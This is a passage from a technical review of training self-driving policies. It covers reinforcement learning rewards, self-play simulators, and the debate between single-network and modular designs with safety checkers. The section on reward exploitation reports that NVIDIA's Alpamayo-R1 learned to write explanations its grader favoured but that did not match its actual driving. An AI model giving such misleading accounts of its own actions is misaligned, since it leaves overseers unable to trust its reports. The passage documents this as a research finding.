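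The gain was much smaller on the short routes of Bench2Drive. The imitation policy SimLingo scored 85.1, and the version of *CLEAR* with the same language model scored 85.9. The success rate rose from 53 to 69 percent in situations where the car had to give way, but fell from 83 to 68 percent in those involving traffic signs. The reward penalized running red lights and stop signs, so this decline is hard to attribute to a missing reward term.

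Shi and colleagues chose a reward that is highest for the driving that gets the highest benchmark score. The reward is therefore well suited to the test, but real roads have no such score on which to base a reward. Better imitation can also produce high scores on these routes. TFv6, which learned only by imitation, scored 62 on Longest6, although it used more sensors.

### Rewarding Alpamayo's plans and reasons

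The reinforcement learning stage in *Alpamayo-R1* needs no driving simulator. The model writes several reasons and trajectories for a recorded scene, and a program scores them without carrying them out. The reward has three parts:

- a grade from 0 to 5 from another AI model for how well the written reason matches the reference explanation
- one point if the reason matches the trajectory, and none if it doesn't
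- penalties for the squared distance from the human's path, for a collision with a recorded road user, and for jerk, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the answers for one scene with each other, so it doesn't need a network that estimates future rewards. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i and r̄ is the group's average, the advantage is Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄. NVIDIA's version gives each answer this weight in training:

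wᵢ = exp(βAᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βAⱼ)

With β = 1, four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1 get weights of 53, 20, 20 and 7 percent. A Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps the model close to the version trained by imitation.

NVIDIA tested this stage on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, again using recorded scenes:

| Training | Average distance from the human's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
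| Reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for reasons and consistency | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| The same, plus a safety reward | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The safety reward accounts for most of the drop in close encounters. But this is an open-loop result.

NVIDIA's newer training framework, AlpaGym, applies GRPO while the model drives in AlpaSim. According to NVIDIA, it includes simulated traffic that reacts to the car, which *RAD*'s scenes lacked. NVIDIA's guide gives no driving results for the method, but *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports closed-loop results in AlpaSim for another vision-language model. Reinforcement learning cut the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 24 to 12 percent and raised the score for incidents that were the car's fault from 0.27 to 0.37.

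### Training a better demonstrator

Reinforcement learning can also improve imitation indirectly by producing a better driver to copy. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) point out that people drive well but are poor at providing the labels DAgger needs for the situations a learner reaches. CARLA's built-in autopilot can label as many situations as needed, but it follows hand-written rules and drives less well than people.

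They therefore trained a privileged teacher, called Roach, without demonstrations. It receives a top-down drawing of the road, the route, other road users and traffic lights, taken from the simulator, which is much easier to learn from than camera images. Roach trained with PPO for 10 million steps, or about 280 hours of driving at ten steps per simulated second. This took less than a week on a computer with one graphics processor.

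Zhang and colleagues added two penalties to an existing reward. One was for large steering changes, to stop the car from weaving, and the other grew with speed, to prevent violations at high speed. They also used the way each drive ended to guide exploration. Training shifted the actions of the last ten seconds toward braking after a collision or a red-light violation, and toward accelerating if the car had got stuck.

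Roach then labeled the situations reached by a camera-based student, a version of CILRS. The student learned to reproduce Roach's preferred action, its probabilities for different actions, its estimate of future reward, and the internal features from which it chose its actions. These features are the same in sunshine and rain because the drawing Roach receives as input doesn't show the weather.

The student completed 78 percent of NoCrash trips in dense traffic in a new town with new weather. The original CILRS completed 24 percent, but it trained on fixed recordings, so part of the gain comes from DAgger.

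A teacher trained by reinforcement learning can drive inconsistently. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran two CARLA experts three times each through the same emergency-braking scene. The rule-based expert drove identically every time, but the speed of Think2Drive, the expert trained by reinforcement learning, varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 3 meters per second. A student that copies a single speed from such a teacher may learn an average speed that the teacher never used.

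### When a policy exploits its reward

Reinforcement learning favors any behavior that raises the reward, including behavior the designer did not intend. The policy that Lu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone had no reward for progress, and it covered only 71 percent of the distance the human driver did. In one scene, it slowed down in the middle of an intersection, and another vehicle hit it from behind. It also swerved and accelerated abruptly more often than people do, because the reward had no term for comfort.

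When NVIDIA rewarded *Alpamayo-R1* only for its reasons, the model learned to write explanations that the grader scored highly but that didn't match its driving. NVIDIA could correct most of this mismatch only because it had separately measured the consistency between reasons and trajectories.

These examples are mild, and a policy can also exploit flaws in a simulator. PilotNet learned to use image distortions as steering cues even without a reward, because its team kept choosing the networks with the best simulator scores. Reinforcement learning automates that selection and repeats it millions of times. A single score is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* recommends considering progress and safety incidents alongside the AlpaSim score.

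### What companies say they use

Waymo says that reinforcement learning is one of the techniques behind its cars' separate safety system, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It also calls closed-loop simulation, where traffic reacts to the car, essential for reinforcement learning. But it doesn't say how much of the driving policy itself comes from rewards and how much from imitation.

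NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super with reinforcement learning after imitation, but that model is too large to run in a car. NVIDIA did test Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets and reports that the car drove without human intervention. It gives no mileage and no comparison with a version trained only by imitation, so the test doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed on the road.

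## Training by self-play without human trajectories

In most of these systems, reinforcement learning improves a policy that has already learned from people, but it can also start from an untrained network. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) did this with a real car at the British company Wayve. The team mounted a camera on a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, and let a small network control its steering and speed on a 250-meter stretch of road. Each attempt ended when the car left its lane and could not recover, and a safety driver took over. The reward was the car's forward speed, so the total for each attempt was the distance covered before the takeover. The network learned to follow the lane in a handful of attempts, although the team had first tuned the training settings in a simulator.

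This reward is simple because a person decides what counts as a failure. But Kendall and colleagues pointed out that a car can travel further, and so earn more reward, by avoiding difficult maneuvers such as turning right across traffic in Britain. A single car also gathers experience slowly, and someone has to catch every mistake.

Training in a simulator avoids the danger of real roads, but the simulator needs other road users. Recorded road users don't react to the car when replayed, and rule-based ones react crudely. In self-play, copies of the policy control all the road users, so the traffic improves along with the driver. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through self-play, without human games to copy.

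### Gigaflow

At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Instead of camera images, each driver in their simulator, Gigaflow, receives the shape of the nearby road, the stop lines and traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, but not their destinations. The roads come from eight synthetic maps with 136 kilometers of lanes, which Gigaflow stretches and mirrors into 128 versions. It places up to 150 road users at random on a map and gives each a random destination.

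One computer with eight graphics processors runs 38,400 of these worlds at once. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. By comparison, Alpamayo 1 was trained on 80,000 hours of human driving, or about nine years. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometers, the full run costs less than $8,000.

Most simulated driving is uneventful, like most recorded driving. The program therefore discards samples in which an action turned out about as well as the network predicted, which are about 80 percent of the total. Discarding them more than doubled the speed of training.

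#### Cautious and reckless drivers

The reward has nine terms, including ones for reaching waypoints, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position and red lights. Instead of searching for the best weights, the team drew most of them at random for each driver at the start of each drive. The collision term, for example, is:

−(α + 0.1 × speed in meters per second)

The number α lies between 0 and 3. A driver earns one point for reaching a waypoint. In a crash at 10 meters per second, the most cautious driver loses four points and the most reckless loses only one.

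The policy receives its own reward weights as an input, so a single network learns a range of driving styles, and engineers can select a cautious one after training. It does not receive the other drivers' weights, so it has to allow for the chance that they are reckless. The simulator also causes up to 5 percent of drivers to occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 percent to brake sharply for no reason.

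The reward is simpler than a full account of good driving, but designing it still took some care. For instance, traffic lights in Gigaflow stay red for at most ten seconds. Later rewards count less, so during a longer wait, even a driver with a high penalty for running red lights could gain by running one.

#### Results

With cautious settings, the trained drivers averaged three million kilometers between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers. The figures are not comparable, because every other driver in the simulation was a cautious copy of the same policy, and none of the drivers had to detect anything with a camera.

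Tests in other simulators are more informative. Without further training, the policy scored 92 on CARLA's Longest6 routes, while the best hand-written expert that the team ran scored 83. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. It collided in 0.43 percent of about 44,000 scenes recorded by Waymo, compared with 4.59 percent for a policy trained by behavior cloning.

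In both the nuPlan and the Waymo tests, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, although the paper describes the policy as driving among human drivers in these recorded scenes. The scenes started from real traffic, and in the Waymo test the other cars followed paths that people had driven, but the model's formula determined how they reacted.

Waymo also has a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human traffic. Its usable range is narrow, since traffic that never moves scores 0.50 and the recordings themselves score 0.72. Gigaflow's drivers scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best imitation model listed.

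### Gigapixel and camera images

Gigaflow's policy cannot drive from a camera, and self-play with realistic images would be far too slow. Rowe and colleagues solved this with Gigapixel, a simulator that renders simplified images in which road users are boxes, lanes are thin strips and traffic lights are small spheres. It simulates 50,000 driving steps per second on one graphics processor, and its renderer is about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM's.

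Training has three stages. The first produces a privileged teacher by self-play, much as in Gigaflow, from exact positions instead of images.

In the second stage, which Rowe and colleagues call self-play DAgger, a student learns from the drawn images. As in ordinary DAgger, the teacher labels the situations the student reaches, but the student controls every vehicle, so a busy intersection provides a training example for each car in it. The program copies the current situation into a second simulator, where the teacher drives all the vehicles, and their paths become the student's targets. In a test with a small network, this method reached a given level of driving in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from the images.

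The third stage adapts the student to real cameras. Each training example pairs a real photograph with a box drawing of the same moment. The planning layers stay frozen, and only the image layers change, to minimize:

loss = planning error + λ × |E_real − E_drawn|²

The network computes the features E_real from the photograph and E_drawn from the drawing. The planning error is the difference between the two resulting plans. The network should therefore compute nearly the same features from a photograph of a van as from a drawn box, so the planner can use what it learned in the world of drawn boxes. Without the second term, the regression planner's HUGSIM score fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

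Rowe and colleagues compared these students with the same planner, DrivoR, trained on human trajectories:

| Planner | Training | HUGSIM score | Extreme scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Human trajectories | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Regression | Self-play | 33.2 | 24.6 |
| Scoring | Human trajectories | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Scoring | Human trajectories and simulated recoveries | 38.1 | 25.8 |
| Scoring | Self-play | 38.5 | 21.6 |

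Self-play helped the regression planner much more than the scoring planner. When the human-trained scoring planner also learned from simulated examples of recovery, the self-play version was ahead by only 0.4 points. On the hard scenes of NAVSIM v2, the human-trained planner with recovery examples scored 54.7 and the self-play version scored 50.1.

Another comparison suggests that most of the gain came from practice in closed loop, which methods based on human recordings can also provide. The regression planner scored 18.6 when trained in Gigapixel by behavior cloning, 30.1 when trained by DAgger with a single learning car, and 33.2 when the student controlled every car.

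In the extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the human-trained planner did better. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to drive fast and often outran the attackers, while the self-play planner gave way and got stuck. Over the whole test, the human-trained planner's collisions happened at an average of 5.27 meters per second, compared with 1.95 for the self-play planner. A planner may therefore score higher in these scenes while driving more dangerously.

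### DriveZero

DriveZero, from the carmaker Xiaomi, also trains a teacher first and a camera planner second. The teacher starts from random weights and learns by reinforcement learning in scenes from nuPlan. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The reward at each step is:

reward = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆ / 110)

Here h is a penalty for events that end the drive, such as a collision; d is 1 if the drive has ended and 0 otherwise; and g is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores q rate safety, rule-following and comfort from 0 to 1. A drive has up to 110 steps. Because the scores are multiplied, a car cannot make up for one kind of bad driving by doing well on the rest. If it gets 0.5 for one score and 1 for the others, it earns half as much for that step as it would with all 1s.

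In the version tested on nuPlan, the other cars in this teacher's training followed the Intelligent Driver Model or their recorded trajectories, so the teacher did not learn by self-play. The simulator also supports self-play, but the Xiaomi team found that it helped little on nuPlan, where the reacting traffic is rule-based.

When driving, the teacher can also search for a better action. It samples up to 64 actions, simulates each a few steps ahead, and switches from its first choice only if another looks clearly better. The search raised its average score over six nuPlan tests from 93.01 to 93.57. These scores are for the teacher, which receives exact positions and a map, not for the camera planner. Another self-play teacher, in *TerraTransfer++* (2026), scored 94.19 on one of the nuPlan test sets, compared with 92.28 for the best earlier planner trained by imitation.

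The camera planner learns from 100,000 recorded scenes and never drives during training. In each scene, the teacher drives on from the recorded position, and the planner learns to predict the teacher's path from the camera images. The planner proposes 64 trajectories and picks the one with the best predicted NAVSIM score. With additional simulated scenes, it scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers, and it scored 46.6 on HUGSIM, 8.1 points more than Gigapixel.

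The team also trained a smaller version of the planner on different targets:

| Training target | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Human trajectories | 93.92 |
| The teacher's trajectories | 93.61 |
| The teacher's trajectories, with additional goals | 94.41 |

The teacher's advantage over the human driver came entirely from the additional goals, for which the recordings contain no human trajectory. When both had the same goal, the teacher's driving was not a better example than the human's.

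### What it means to beat a human recording

Replayed human driving averages 83.1 over the six nuPlan tests, 10.5 points less than DriveZero's teacher. Three of the tests use replayed traffic and three use traffic that reacts, and the gap differs greatly between them:

| | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| DriveZero's teacher, with search | 94.2 | 92.9 |

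As in Dauner and colleagues' tests, the human recording does worse when the other cars react, because it cannot respond to them. This accounts for most of the 10.5-point gap. The three-point lead with replayed traffic is a fairer comparison, although the human's score there also depends on how the benchmark weighs progress, comfort and safety.

The NAVSIM result shows how much that weighting matters:

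| | Human recording | DriveZero's camera planner |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| On the road | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The planner was slightly worse than the human on all three safety measures but beat the human overall by making more progress. In scenes the Xiaomi team selected, the human hesitates or stays stopped on a clear road while the planner drives on. The planner may be driving better, or the human may have had a reason to wait that the benchmark doesn't record, such as a passenger getting out.

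The scores are still evidence of skill. DriveZero's teacher scores 91 on a harder set of scenes with replayed traffic, where PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that did so well on nuPlan in 2023, scores only 65. The scores show that a policy can drive very well by these measures without copying a human path, but they don't show that people would judge it the better driver.

### Conventions that people do not share

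Cars trained by self-play could learn to keep left in a country where people keep right. Testing copies of the policy together would not reveal the problem, because they would all keep left. A reward can forbid driving on the wrong side, but traffic also depends on many smaller conventions, such as who goes first at a narrow gap.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found such habits when trying to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line, both driven by their policy. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, so a policy that pulls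 out in front of them could cause a crash.

The reward contained no term for yielding, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded. They penalized crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they examined, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. These policies were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, had far less practice, and scored at most 23 on Longest6. Gigaflow may therefore not have the same faults, but following its general recipe doesn't guarantee similar results.

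A little human driving may correct much of this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a small policy by behavior cloning on 30 minutes of recordings. They then trained a second policy by self-play, with a reward only for reaching the goal safely and a penalty for departing from the first policy's choices. They tested it among replayed human drivers:

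| Training | Human driving used | Collisions that were the car's fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, with closed-loop fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The policy trained by pure self-play sometimes drove through narrow gaps, while the policy trained with human data waited for others to pass. However, the car left the road more often with human data, and replayed drivers cannot show how people would respond to it. Still, the result suggests that recordings are more useful for teaching conventions than basic driving skill, and that very few are needed to do so. *SPACeR* (2025), which calls divergence from human behavior a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, instead rewards the policy for resembling a large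 model of human driving. Rowe and colleagues, who deliberately left out human trajectories, also expect the most capable real-world policies to combine self-play with human data.

### What still comes from people

"Without human trajectories" means that no human path serves as the training target. The systems still depend on people in other ways:

| | Gigaflow | Gigapixel | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|---|
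| Maps | Synthetic | Real | Real |
| Starting scenes | Random | 335,000 recorded scenes | About 923,000 recorded scenes |
| Goals | Random points | Not copied as a path | Points the human driver later reached |
| Pedestrians in training | Copies of the policy | Replayed | Replayed |
| Camera images | None | Real photographs paired with drawings | Driving and internet images |

During training, the goals for DriveZero's teacher are positions on the human's path, though the teacher does not have to follow that path. Its camera planner starts with image layers trained to reproduce the features of four existing vision models. Those models learned from large collections of internet photographs and, in some cases, from people's descriptions of them. Engineers also wrote all the rewards, and the camera planners choose among their trajectories partly by using a scoring formula that people designed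 for a benchmark.

Self-play does not always require recorded scenes. Gigaflow uses none, and neither does *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together from computer-generated starting positions. Simulators that represent objects as boxes also leave out details that are harder to replace. Rowe and colleagues list debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting.

Gigaflow's policy has driven only in simulation, and the published tests of Gigapixel use benchmarks built from real recordings. Xiaomi has put DriveZero's teacher on a small fleet of cars and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. For these cars, it trained the teacher by self-play, with scenes and goals taken from its own recordings. The car's separate detection, mapping and navigation modules supplied the inputs, so the demonstration did not test the end-to-end camera planner. Xiaomi does not report the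 distance driven or the number of interventions.

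## Choosing between one network and separate modules

Many developers, including Xiaomi, now combine trained planners with separate modules, but they still disagree about how much of the driving a single trained network should handle.

### The case for one network

Bojarski and colleagues argued for a single network in 2016, when they presented DAVE-2. In a modular system, engineers tune each part to a goal that is easy to define and check, such as accurate lane detection. But a half-meter error in the position of another car matters much more if that car is alongside than if it is 80 meters ahead, and an average detection score counts both errors equally. Engineers can give more weight to errors at close range, but that corrects only the differences they have thought of. If all the parts train together, each one learns whatever improves the driving.

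Bojarski and colleagues' second argument, from 2020, is that hand-designed interfaces lose information. They described a bridge near their office where a system with hand-written rules could follow the road at first but would probably fail 50 meters further on, where the pavement had many patches. A lane detector that outputs either a line or nothing cannot pass on faint evidence of where the lane might be. Similarly, Weng and colleagues' planner had far more collisions when it received boxes around other road users instead of the learned features used to predict those boxes.

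Losing information between modules can also help. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, who run Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems to carmakers, argue in their undated slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* that a restricted interface makes a system less flexible but also less likely to learn accidental patterns. CILRS, for example, reacted better to cars whose model and color were common in its training data. A planner that receives only positions and speeds cannot learn to depend on color, although the detector might still miss an unusual car.

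Wayve and Tesla also argue that nobody can write rules for every driving situation. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai replies that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot start over after a mistake. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the interview includes no test results.

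### The sample-complexity argument

The best-known argument for modules is about how much data it takes to reach a very low failure rate, or even to confirm it. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) begins with testing. Suppose a car may fail in at most one in a million situations. A network that fails twice as often still gets through 500,000 situations on average before its first failure, so a much shorter test cannot expose it. By the 3/n rule from the section on testing, confirming the target takes about three million situations without a failure, and training the network probably takes far more.

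A modular system may need less data, because some crashes happen only if several things go wrong at once. For example, the car may hit another vehicle if that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it:

P(crash) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss | dangerous position)

The last term is the probability of missing a vehicle that is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this is no higher than the probability of missing a vehicle in general, because dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easier to detect. If a vehicle is in a dangerous position in one of every 1,000 situations, and the detector misses one of every 1,000 vehicles, a crash happens at most once in a million situations. Engineers can confirm each rate with about 3,000 examples.

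A second sensor adds another factor. If a crash requires T separate failures z₁ to z_T, the bound is:

P(crash) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

The number c is an upper limit on how much more likely each failure becomes when the others have already happened. In the paper's example, three failures, each with a probability of about one in a million, and c = 1.1 give a bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

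The weak point is c, the factor by which the combined failure rate exceeds the rate expected if the sensors failed independently. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million. But if the radar misses a tenth of the vehicles that the camera misses, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. To show that the radar still misses only one in 1,000 of those vehicles, engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 that the camera had missed. Finding those would take about three million vehicles, which is as much data as testing the sensors separately was supposed to save. Engineers can stage some camera failures, but only the kinds they can think of.

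The bound for the whole car also has a remainder:

P(car fails) ≤ 2 × Σ P(module j fails) + P(car fails | no module fails)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the last term is close to zero and give a bursting tire as an example. But the term also covers every situation for which nobody designed a module, such as an officer waving cars through a red light. Developers of end-to-end systems worry about these situations.

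Later theoretical work supports both sides, although it is not about driving. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that a learner that sees every intermediate step of a calculation needs no more examples for a long calculation than for a short one, while a learner that sees only the final answer may need a number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of steps. But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task in which a single step takes many examples to learn and the whole task takes none, because the final answer is always the same. Similarly, a car that should stop for every kind of construction vehicle does not have to learn to tell them apart.

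#### Mobileye's current position

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (May 2026) made a new argument against relying on more data alone. Many common scenes allow several good actions, but each recording shows only one. Training therefore keeps pushing the network back and forth even after it has learned how often people choose each action. This noise drowns out the few examples of rare scenes. In their simplified network, the number of training steps needed to learn a scene grows with 1/p², where p is the scene's probability, so a scene ten times as rare takes 100 times as many steps.

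They also calculate that a hundredfold reduction in error would take 10²⁰ times as much data, using an exponent of 0.1 from research on language models. The driving studies described earlier found larger exponents. With the 0.188 that Zheng and colleagues measured, the factor is about 40 billion, and with the 0.396 from Naumann and colleagues it is about 110,000, ignoring the floor in their curve. Both driving exponents are for distance from a human's path, not crashes, but the gap between these factors shows that the conclusion depends heavily on using an exponent from language models.

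Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that their analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work." In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they call scaling necessary but not sufficient. They also present Meteor, an AI agent that identifies a type of failure, finds or generates similar scenes, and adds them to the training data. This method could also help a single network, so the newer argument is a stronger case against collecting data indiscriminately than for using separate modules.

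Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) explains that the company still builds its cars' software from separate parts for sensing, planning and acting, with several kinds of sensor and fixed safety rules called RSS. One reason is that joint training can waste a redundant sensor. Suppose two sensors are easy to learn from and a third is hard, and each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A jointly trained network soon relies on the two easy ones. The third could then help only when those two disagree, which is rare, so the network learns to use it very slowly. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz prove this for a small artificial example. Training a separate system for each sensor and taking a majority vote avoids the problem, provided their errors are independent.

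### Finding faults and changing rules

When a modular car hits something, engineers can check whether the detector missed the object or the planner failed to respond to it, then repair the faulty part. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy concedes that modules were "so much easier to debug," but says Tesla gave them up because human values were so hard to write as code. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system but is still studying its safety. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that the system is the most advanced but that it is hard to see how it makes decisions.

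Engineers can inspect a single network's intermediate outputs, but the planner in UniAD, one such network, also reacted to cars that were missing from those outputs. Large numbers of modules are also hard to maintain. Waymo once had separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and now calls that design "modular spaghetti."

Modules also make rules easier to change. If a state raises the minimum distance for passing a cyclist from 1 to 1.5 meters, an engineer can change one number in a hand-written planner. A network trained on older recordings needs new examples, a different reward or an outside constraint. But even changing one number might leave the car stuck behind cyclists on narrow streets, so engineers would have to test the whole system again.

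### Most systems lie in between

Yuji Fujita of the consultancy PwC said at a Japanese industry conference in September 2026 that mainstream development combines hand-written safety constraints with end-to-end AI (日経ビジネス電子版, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). Mobileye's modular system includes a network that outputs control commands directly, as a less reliable backup. Waymo trains the components of its main model together and passes learned features between them, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road maps (Waymo, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

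Many hybrids combine a planner with a checker and a fallback. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz calculate how reliable such a combination can be. Suppose each of the three parts is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The combination fails in three cases:

- The planner is wrong, and the checker approves its plan.
- The planner is wrong, the checker rejects its plan, and the fallback is also wrong.
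- The planner is right, but the checker rejects its plan, and the fallback is wrong.

Each case has a probability of about ε², so the total is about 3ε². If ε is one in 1,000, the combination fails in about three situations per million. But if a single cause, such as glare, misleads all three parts once in 10,000 situations, it adds 100 failures per million.

To compare three ways of arranging these parts, suppose a delivery van is double-parked on a two-lane street with a solid center line. The car can pass only by crossing the line. Many places allow this to get around an obstruction if the other lane is clear, but a cyclist is approaching in that lane, partly hidden by the van.

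#### A learned planner with an independent check

In Waymo's cars, a learned model proposes a trajectory from camera, lidar and radar data. A separate AI-based validation layer then checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks it if it breaks a limit or risks a collision.

At the van, the planner might propose passing before it has detected the cyclist. The validation layer blocks the plan and prevents a crash if it detects the cyclist, but if it wrongly judges the lane to be clear, the car pulls out. The layer can also be too strict. If it forbids crossing any solid line, the car waits behind the van even after the cyclist has gone by, so engineers have to write the legal exception into the rule or train the layer to recognize it.

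How much the layer helps with the hidden cyclist depends on where its information comes from. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description, a single decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, an error earlier in the model could make both the plan and the check wrong. A layer with its own object detection would avoid this, but it still couldn't detect the cyclist if the van blocked every sensor's view.

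Waymo's descriptions do not explain what the car does after a rejection, but research systems offer some possibilities. SafetyNet, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) summarizes, can modify a dangerous trajectory instead of rejecting it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) searches for another maneuver and brakes if none passes its check, but the braking itself does not have to pass. Braking is usually safe behind the van, but stopping beside it leaves the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

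#### Two systems with an arbiter

NVIDIA runs a conventional, safety-certified perception and planning system alongside an end-to-end system based on Alpamayo. Each produces a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one. In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the car goes back to the "simpler, safer guardrail system" when the evaluator's confidence in the situation is low (TechInformed, *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*, 2026).

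At the van, Alpamayo might propose passing while the conventional system proposes stopping. If the arbiter wrongly rates Alpamayo's plan as safe, the car pulls out in front of the cyclist, even though the conventional plan was safe. If the arbiter is too cautious, it picks the conventional plan and the car waits longer than necessary. But the conventional system is a complete driving system, so unlike emergency braking, it can continue the trip once the van leaves.

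The arbiter also has to avoid switching back and forth, or the car might repeatedly pull out and stop. *AutoAgent0* reduces this risk by continuing any maneuver that has passed the check unless a new hazard appears or the car isn't making progress.

Two separately developed systems are less likely to make the same software error. If one fails to recognize a cyclist, the other may succeed. But if both use the same cameras, glare or an obstructed view can mislead them both. An arbiter that chooses between their plans also can't pick a good one if neither system proposes it.

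#### Safety inside the trained system

Wayve's network produces what the company calls a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that more data alone will not eliminate hallucinations. He wants a design that learns from data throughout but is still "functionally safe" and lets the company make a structured argument for its safety.

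A single network can learn from recordings that drivers cross a solid line to pass a parked van, so it may be less likely to get stuck than a system with a rigid rule. It may also learn to pull out when it can't see enough of the oncoming lane, as some drivers do. If the network's safety map misses a cyclist, its planned path probably won't account for the cyclist either, because the same network produces both. No part of the network is fully independent of the rest, though an outside check could still catch the error.

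Tesla also uses an end-to-end network, but it is unclear from Elluswamy's remarks what safety checks it contains. In FSD (Supervised), the human driver is the independent check and the fallback. A driver who is watching the road may notice the cyclist when the network does not. The driver can also brake when the network was right not to. A driverless version lacks this protection.

### Direct comparisons

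The original CARLA paper by Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues included one of the few direct comparisons of the two approaches. Their modular system used a network to label the image, hand-written rules to plan and a conventional controller. The end-to-end system was a network trained by imitation with route commands. The table shows the share of trips each system completed in traffic.

| Test conditions | Modular | End-to-end imitation |
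|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 77% | 83% |
| New town | 24% | 38% |
| New weather | 89% | 82% |
| New town and weather | 44% | 42% |

Neither design was clearly better, and both are far weaker than current systems.

More recent studies mostly compare planners rather than whole driving systems. On ordinary nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic, *Mosaic* (2026) lists scores of 89.87 for the learned Diffusion Planner and 75.60 for the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model. On interPlan, a set of more unusual situations, the rule-based planner scored higher, with 31.20 against 24.71. Both planners receive exact positions from the simulator, so these tests don't measure the effects of perception errors or of information lost at a modular interface. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) comes closer to testing whole systems. It replaces the learned planners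 in end-to-end systems with complete textbook planners, which sometimes drove better.

A fair comparison would require two complete systems built with the same sensors, maps, training data and computing power, and with similar effort. Few research groups can build both, and companies rarely publish the systems they reject. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, also points to the lack of standard benchmarks. Crash records cannot isolate the effect of the architecture either, because companies' cars differ in many other ways. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies the safety of autonomous systems at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end models should be faster to develop but that neither technology is safer.

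### What regulators and standards require

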